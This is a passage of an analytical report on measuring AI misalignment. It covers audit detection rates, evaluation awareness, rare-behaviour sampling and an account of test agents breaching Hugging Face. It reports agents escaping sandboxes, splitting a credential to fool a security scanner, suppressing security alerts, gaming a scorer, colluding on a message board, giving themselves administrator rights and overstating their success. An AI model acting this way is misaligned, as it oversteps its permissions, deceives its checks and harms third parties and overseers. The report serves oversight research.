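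Three successes in four are compatible with a true detection rate from 19 to 99 per cent, which covers the whole table above. In related work, a fully automated audit found 7 of the 10 odd traits that researchers had given a model through instructions, which is compatible with a rate from 35 to 93 per cent. Even these ranges apply to real models only if the planted faults are a random sample of real models' faults, which they are not.

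Researchers can plant only the faults they think of. In most of Anthropic's earlier exercises, they made little effort to make the fault hard to find, and they used models much weaker than Mythos Preview. A dangerous propensity that arose by itself might also be harder to find than a planted one, because training penalises obvious misbehaviour, so whatever survives is more likely to be subtle. But the researchers chose the latest fault because it was hard for an audit to detect, and an accidental fault might be easier to detect.

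Planting faults in models can also test the assumption that there are no false alarms. In one exercise, auditors identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones. In another, a brief review found worrying behaviour in the four comparison models as well, because of how researchers had trained them.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

An audit may also find nothing because the misconduct is rare. If 3,000 independent runs contain no misconduct, the rule used earlier for drug trials gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 10,000 cases of misconduct. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but bringing the limit down to one in ten million would take about 30 million runs without misconduct.

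Those runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, repeating the scenario adds no information. AISI found no sabotage in 297 scenarios, but on that assumption about 1 per cent of similar scenarios could still set it off, however many times AISI ran each one.

Anthropic has also observed misconduct much rarer than this. Its monitoring found dishonesty about reckless actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of the model's responses. At a rate of two in a million, a sample of 3,000 responses would have a 0.6 per cent chance of containing at least one case, while ten million responses would contain about 20. Only large-scale monitoring can reliably find behaviour this rare, and the true rate may be higher because monitors miss some cases.

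Anthropic also argues that a model that attempted serious harm once would probably do so again, which would give monitors another chance to catch it. Suppose the model makes an attempt with the same probability at each of $n$ independent opportunities. The chance of exactly one attempt is then at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1},$$

which is about 37 per cent when $n$ is large. The chance of no attempts or at least two is therefore at least 63 per cent. However, more than half of that 63 per cent consists of cases with no attempt at all. If a model with this propensity makes one attempt, it is more likely than not to make no other. The calculation limits the chance of a single attempt, but it doesn't show that one attempt will lead to more.

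Some researchers want to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action without waiting for one to turn up in a sample. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to calculate it from the structure of the network. Let $M(x)$ be what a model does when given the input $x$, and let $C$ be a detector that outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For inputs drawn from a distribution $D$, the quantity to estimate is

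$$P_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big).$$

Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of the action is at most $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they are always active together, it could be as high as 1 in 100. Estimating the probability therefore requires understanding how the features are related.

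One version of the method approximates the activity in one layer of the network with a bell-shaped distribution, calculates the distribution that best fits the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output. This is meant to expose even a model that nearly always recognises tests, because its rare mistakes would make it measurably more likely than a harmless model to do something catastrophic.

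This is still a research proposal. An approximation that describes typical activity well may miss the rare cases that matter, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. In experiments so far, the Center's methods have not done better than importance sampling, a standard technique that tests unusual inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

### What changed by August

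In August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report, covering Mythos 5 and a more powerful internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that the company's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

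The new report adds two ways of doing harm: undermining research at other AI developers and decisions in major governments. It also separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would appear across many situations and one that would appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is the product of its probability, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities.

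The report defines misalignment as a property of the model's internal computation, so it may not be visible in anything the model does. Whether a computation counts as misaligned depends on what a reasonable person would think of it if they fully understood it, perhaps with tools that do not exist yet. Some claims that a model is aligned therefore cannot be tested now, but they are still falsifiable because better tools could show that they were wrong.

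The argument still depends on models being bad at concealment, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that were false. It also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company plans to keep using arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. But monitoring also relies on behaviour, and a model may behave well in real work because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks the work is a harmless exercise.

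Zvi mainly questions Anthropic's assumption that it would notice serious misconduct. He points to about 141,000 test runs in which its models may have had unintended internet access, including three cases where they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic later found that even that search had missed a set of test records containing a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. The April report had counted the apparent lack of dangerous goals in other models, including Opus 4.6, in favour of Mythos Preview. The intrusions happened during tests of hacking ability and do not show that any model had a consistent harmful goal. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had done something serious about three months before the report, and Anthropic had not noticed.

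Outside reviewers can check some of the evidence that Anthropic withholds from the public. For a pilot report in October 2025, METR and an internal review team saw unpublished evidence. They agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. According to Zvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

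Anthropic could reasonably raise its risk estimate without finding any new sign of harmful intentions. If it started with a 10 per cent probability that a model was dangerous and believed its checks would catch 90 per cent of dangerous models, a clean record would lower that probability to 1.1 per cent. If it then decided that the checks would catch only 70 per cent, the same record would lower it only to 3.2 per cent.

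## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview relied on the model behaving in tests much as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts that in doubt. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test than when it thinks a situation is real, so that tests make it look safer than it is. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers compared a test directly with real work and found worse behaviour in the test.

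### Six models and a warning

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. They tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with what models did in similar situations in real coding work, using anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

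According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models had lower success rates in the test than in use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed that the test was meant to see whether they respected warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material a model will read, succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time. The confusion is understandable, because a warning in a file is also an instruction that didn't come from the user, so a model trying to resist injection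 has a reason to ignore it.

A clearly worded warning might have led to both a correct guess and a good decision, so these two figures don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's real purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it.

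A score in such a test is an average over the guesses that the model makes:

$$S = \sum_g P(g)\,S_g$$

Here $P(g)$ is the share of runs in which the model makes guess $g$ about the test's purpose (including no guess), and $S_g$ is its success rate in those runs. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent. If the guesses account for the whole difference between the groups, making the purpose obvious in every run would have raised this rate to about 61 per cent, and misleading the model every time would have lowered it to about 23 per cent, without changing how safe the model is.

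The size of the error varied so much between models that the score is hard to use, even if a test that understates safety errs on the side of caution. With gaps like these, a model that respected warnings in 46 per cent of test runs might respect them in 56 to 84 per cent of real cases. OpenAI uses fixed tests like this one to compare models and catch regressions, but a model that beat another by 20 points in the test could still do worse in real work.

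The caution also does not carry over to other tests. If a test's purpose is easy to guess and the right answer is obvious, the same tendency would raise the score. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned in a 3 December post that evaluation awareness can make developers overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave.

The comparison covers six models from one developer, and the researchers could match test situations with real ones only approximately. If the warnings were clearer in the real situations than in the tests, part of the gap would come from that difference rather than from awareness. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, which supports the explanation based on guesses, but six models is a small sample for establishing a pattern.

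### When awareness makes a model look safer

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a clearer example of the usual worry that models behave better when they are told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave it a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

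Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice concluded that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, Fable 5.2 cheated less on the honeypots largely because it recognised them. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also gives a clue to the test's purpose, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's plainer statement did not.

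Researchers have also altered models' internals to change their awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a similar result from one of Anthropic's system cards. Suppressing one internal representation of being in a test led to moderately more misaligned behaviour in the company's audits, while suppressing others had much smaller effects.

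The same kind of intervention can also make a model look worse. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, researchers shifted the internal activity of QwQ, a reasoning model, towards awareness of being tested. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 36.2 to 56.3 per cent, perhaps because it treated the requests as part of a test and therefore harmless.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an extreme case that Anthropic produced on purpose. The company trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This "Hacker Opus" did no worse than the regular model on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would do such things when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible.

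These results are compatible because the effect of test awareness depends on what a model thinks the test rewards, which may be caution, obedience or finishing the task by any means. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found this in one model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a user testing its boundaries.

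Knowing how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is not enough to correct a test result. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge using evidence from the model's internal activity connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

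### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may not mention it, and even a model that does mention it may behave no differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only recognition in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

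A model with a high score of this kind can still mistake many real conversations for tests. In a related experiment, six models classified real coding conversations as tests in about half of their answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will recognise real work as real.

Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise one. Li and colleagues cite work in which models without written reasoning mentioned a test in under 1 per cent of cases, though nothing in their behaviour suggested that they were unaware. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* looks for this unstated awareness using a model that others had trained on documents saying that evaluators like a certain style of code annotation and ordinary users don't. If the model adds more of these annotations than usual, it probably believes that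 it is in a test, even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. The method works only on models that have had this training, so it can show that unstated awareness exists but can't measure it in a commercial product.

Some of the clearest evidence on how models come to reason about being tested comes from the training of OpenAI's o3. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about how a model will be graded or monitored, as opposed to reasoning about the task itself. While o3 was learning to solve problems, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which its output included a remark that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Nobody had trained it on tests of that kind.

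The effect of the later safety training was hard to interpret. One test pressured the model to falsify a log that showed values over a permitted limit. Between the end of the problem-solving training and release, misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of runs, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model might have learned to be honest or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In another test, where the task was impossible and the model could pretend to have finished it, safety training hardly reduced metagaming.

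They also found metagaming in real use, but in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal Codex conversations, far below the 4.6 to 23.5 per cent that Hsu and Arnesen reported. The figures are not directly comparable, because Hsu and Arnesen studied other models and picked out moments that resembled their test, whereas the lower figure covers all kinds of work. Still, the contrast suggests that metagaming is most common when something unusual comes up, and those moments matter most for safety.

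### Describing an action and taking it

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* objects to grading a model's answers about described situations because answering differs so much from acting. A questionnaire condenses the situation into a paragraph, points out the moral problem and often lists options. An agent may have to notice the problem itself among thousands of lines of files and error messages. It can do things that no list would include, and each result changes what it does next. To answer the questionnaire accurately, the model would have to predict how it would behave under these conditions and report that prediction honestly.

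There is some evidence that labelling a situation hypothetical is enough to change how a model responds. QwQ complied with 69.7 per cent of harmful requests presented as hypothetical and 36.2 per cent of those presented as real. Answers also depend on whether the prompt mentions an audience, so a single answer is an unreliable record even of what a model claims it would do. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes a study by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues in which ten models chose between two responses to everyday dilemmas, one that followed a rule and one that expressed a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 points in one model and about 50 in another.

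A model can also state the right rule and then break it. Alibaba Cloud and three universities tested this with REDAgentBench, which attacks agents that have access to files, email and banking services in a closed environment. According to an AI-assisted blog post by Sečkár, *Agentické systémy porušujú bezpečnostné pravidlá, ktoré tesne predtým samy uviedli*, the researchers counted a breach only if the services' logs confirmed it. In 510 of 2,846 confirmed breaches, the agent had stated the relevant rule beforehand, so it would have passed a questionnaire about that rule. In 156 of those, it had also acknowledged that the step was forbidden or that it lacked permission. These figures come from a single model, and another Alibaba model judged whether it had stated the rule, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

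Questionnaires are easy to run, and a bad answer is a useful warning. But good answers are weak evidence that a system will behave well in use, because a system needs more than knowledge of a rule to follow it.

### The model that kept trying

Testing a model as an agent can still miss failures if the test is much shorter than the real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. It had been through the company's usual tests, but staff who used it saw failures that those tests had not captured.

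In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and submitted the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

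In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole credential. It said in its reasoning and to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner. The behaviour became visible once the model had enough time and a reason to continue, without anyone having to see through a deception.

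Persistence alone can greatly change how often a model escapes a sandbox. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of working, a model that stopped after 10 attempts would escape about 10 per cent of the time, while one that made 300 attempts would escape about 95 per cent of the time. A test that ended after 10 attempts couldn't distinguish the two models.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and it added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if the command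 had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is a good example of how observing systems in use can repair a set of tests. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that if developers keep turning the misbehaviour they catch into tests and then improve the model until it passes, they may also be selecting for misbehaviour they don't catch.

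### What realistic tests and real use can repair

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that, unlike in traditional tests, models in its simulation showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often as in real use. The simulation also predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. Its predictions were better than forecasts based on the previous model's record for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This evidence is promising but thin, since a method no better than the alternative would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about one time in nine.

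Test scenarios also become less convincing as models improve. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of models is better at spotting invented data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if its simulated tools return inconsistent results.

A model may also behave differently in use even if it believed the test was real. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that designs a company's security system in a test, believing the work is real. If the developer then uses the model for a different kind of security work, the result may not carry over. Behaviour also depends on the software around the model. Muller (2026), in *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter*, reports OpenAI's finding that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure in cybersecurity tests fell more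 than 100-fold with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. The same model can therefore look dangerous or fairly safe depending on the set-up used in the test.

Records of real use avoid most of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent and of overstating success in about 2 per cent. In some of these cases, agents merged code into a project without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. These rates are directly relevant to ordinary users, and no tester had to invent the situations.

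Developers see only the use they monitor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that if a model behaves well because it expects somebody to check, it may behave worse where it believes nobody will, for example with a customer whose data the developer does not keep. An agent can also interfere with the monitoring. Muller recounts that in October 2026 one of OpenAI's coding agents, which had instructions not to send Slack messages, took this to cover automated security alerts and told another agent to suppress them.

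Developers can also search for failures on purpose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this as its third method, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. AI auditors with a lot of computing power try to provoke misbehaviour, and they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that these audits don't show how often such things happen in use. They can reveal that a failure is possible, which helps a developer to fix it, but an estimate of risk would need the rate.

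None of these methods samples a situation in which a system could really do irreversible harm on a large scale. A tester can't allow the harm to happen, so the test has to be a simulation, and the model may recognise it as one. Developers also try not to give a model such an opportunity in use, so the records contain few cases or none. If one use in 100 million offered a real opportunity, ten million records would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case. If those records showed no harm, they would be strong evidence that the system is safe in ordinary work, but almost no evidence of what it would do when it could cause irreversible harm.

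OpenAI's repair in July also depended on being able to undo the damage after the first failure, and the company could not undo all of it. It quickly withdrew the model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. That loss was trivial, but Muller reports that in April an agent running on Claude deleted the main database and the backups of a software company called PocketOS, despite explicit instructions against destructive actions.

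Small irreversible acts like these give some evidence of how a model would handle larger ones. A model that is merely careless will probably be careless in large matters too, so its small accidents give warning. Small acts are much weaker evidence about a model that behaves well because it expects people to catch and correct it. Its record in small matters would be clean, but it might act differently given an opportunity so large that nobody could correct it afterwards.

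## What the attack on Hugging Face shows about AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was unscripted and had real effects. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

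### How the attack unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program, using only the flaw named in its instructions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also put each agent in a separate sandbox, with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact the others. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

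Several warnings preceded the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took control of that service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it and resumed its tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

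On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help inside the new copy of the service. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided work, recruited volunteers for risky experiments and eventually signed messages to prevent impersonation.

One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and the next day hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in all. They ran commands on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied private data and four private code repositories.

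Many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

### Why the investigators pointed to the scoring

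Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. Because OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, they could have given a distorted picture. It later supplied transcripts of nearly all the agents that had used the main board. To check that the set was nearly complete, Wijk and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

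They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored, rather than to steal answers. The sequence of events supports this, because the agents already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong route. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

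Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
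| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's report instead emphasises the solutions, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

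Wijk and colleagues did not quantify their confidence, but they said it was lower than it would be for a simpler incident. They had no time to check the classifications carefully. The AI agents that classified the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, though the known fakes were small and obvious. The conclusion about the scorer is still fairly secure because it also rests on what the attacking agents already had when the attack began.

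OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

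### Three explanations and their predictions

To predict what similar agents would do elsewhere, we need to know why the agents in July were willing to go so far, not just what they were after.

The agents may have been pursuing only a score. OpenAI gives a similar account, describing the incident as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, and as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22 per cent of the test, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

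If this explanation is right, future agents will be dangerous mainly when they can't earn a score honestly, and better-designed tasks would prevent most of the trouble. More capable agents could still do more damage when a task is blocked. The explanation fits one leading coordinator, which seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face after finding no link to its own target. It fits less well with the agents that agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents thought they could no longer succeed, but at least one had a large budget left and hesitated before agreeing.

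A milder explanation is that the agents poorly understood the limits of their task. Fortune (2026) suggests that they may not have regarded the attack as cheating, and quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If so, clearer instructions would help, and the problem would shrink as models become better at understanding what people want.

The agents' written reasoning is evidence against the simplest version of this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. The agents seem to have recognised the limit and given it too little weight.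 Instructions may still affect how much weight they give it, since OpenAI's models became far less likely to attack infrastructure in later tests that used the software and standing instructions of its public products.

The most worrying possibility is that agents generally tend to seek access, whether or not the task requires it. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one case, which had nothing to do with a hacking test, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time.

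If this explanation is right, agents would also collect credentials and permissions during ordinary office work, even when they didn't need them, and more training of the same kind would strengthen the habit. The evidence from July is mixed. Two thirds of the 100 attackers showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials, but nearly all of them were also interested in the scorer. Some showed restraint. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering.

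The first and third explanations can both be true. A model that earns rewards by breaking limits when a task is blocked may learn a habit that carries over to situations where no reward is at stake. A tester could look for this habit by giving agents solvable tasks, leaving credentials they don't need within reach and counting how many agents take them. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants future investigations to cover both.

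### The chimpanzee problem

A year before the attack, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) against reading human motives into AI behaviour. They compare research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers were impressed, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Nim may simply have learned that signing a lot brought food sooner.

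Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory and describes models in mental terms without justification. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story usually omit that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. In other studies, researchers told a model to underperform and then reported that it had, which might show only that models follow instructions.

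By these standards, the Hugging Face evidence is much better than an anecdote. Wijk and colleagues had a nearly complete record, and they counted how often behaviours occurred as well as quoting examples. But the 700 attackers were not independent cases, because nearly all were copies of one model and they could read each other's messages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. However, the board was full of prompts to do so, which came from other agents and not, as in Nim's case, from human trainers.

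The incident also had no proper control group. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks is useful, but they may have differed in other ways, such as how long agents spent on them. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board. A controlled experiment would vary one thing at a time, for example by giving the same model the same impossible task with and without messages from other agents.

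The agents' behaviour meets only part of the definition of scheming. They planned strategically against OpenAI's wishes, tried to deceive the automated scorer and tried to get past security checks. But Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. They also found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did.

The hardest problem to avoid is describing agents in mental terms. Wijk and colleagues write of agents that believed things, felt excitement and acted out of altruism. Their evidence is largely the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect the process that produced the actions. The apparent altruism could come from training, since OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in certain settings. It is more cautious, and still alarming, to say only that agents wrote that an action was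 unauthorised and then took it.

### Harm without intention

One reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that harm does not depend on whether the agents had intentions. Hugging Face had to repair its systems whatever the agents or OpenAI intended, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated a version of this reply. They accept that a capable system can be dangerous without any propensity to scheme, but consider that risk to be of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant system what to do. In ExploitGym, the agents were told to use only the specified flaw, and hundreds of them did something else. Whatever explains this, the models were not compliant enough for that reassurance to apply.

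The choice between the three explanations does matter for predicting what agents will do next, because they lead to different remedies. To make these predictions, researchers need to know which circumstances bring out the behaviour and which suppress it, but not whether an agent has feelings or conscious aims.

Summerfield and colleagues also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the stakes are high. This is compatible with Price's low bar for taking a danger seriously, because a company can shut down a model on modest evidence without claiming that the evidence is strong.

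### Other breaches during tests

AI agents under test in 2026 had real targets besides Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were responsible for the four intrusions already described. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

The measured rate of attacks depends on whether agents that acted together are counted as independent cases. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in about 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack, a rate between 0.7 and 3.5 per cent. That is hundreds of times higher than Anthropic's rate, but if the 700 agents are counted as one joint attack, OpenAI's rate falls to one in tens of thousands of runs, which is similar to Anthropic's.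 Neither count is a reliable forecast, because the two companies' tests differed and few runs may have offered a real opportunity for an attack.

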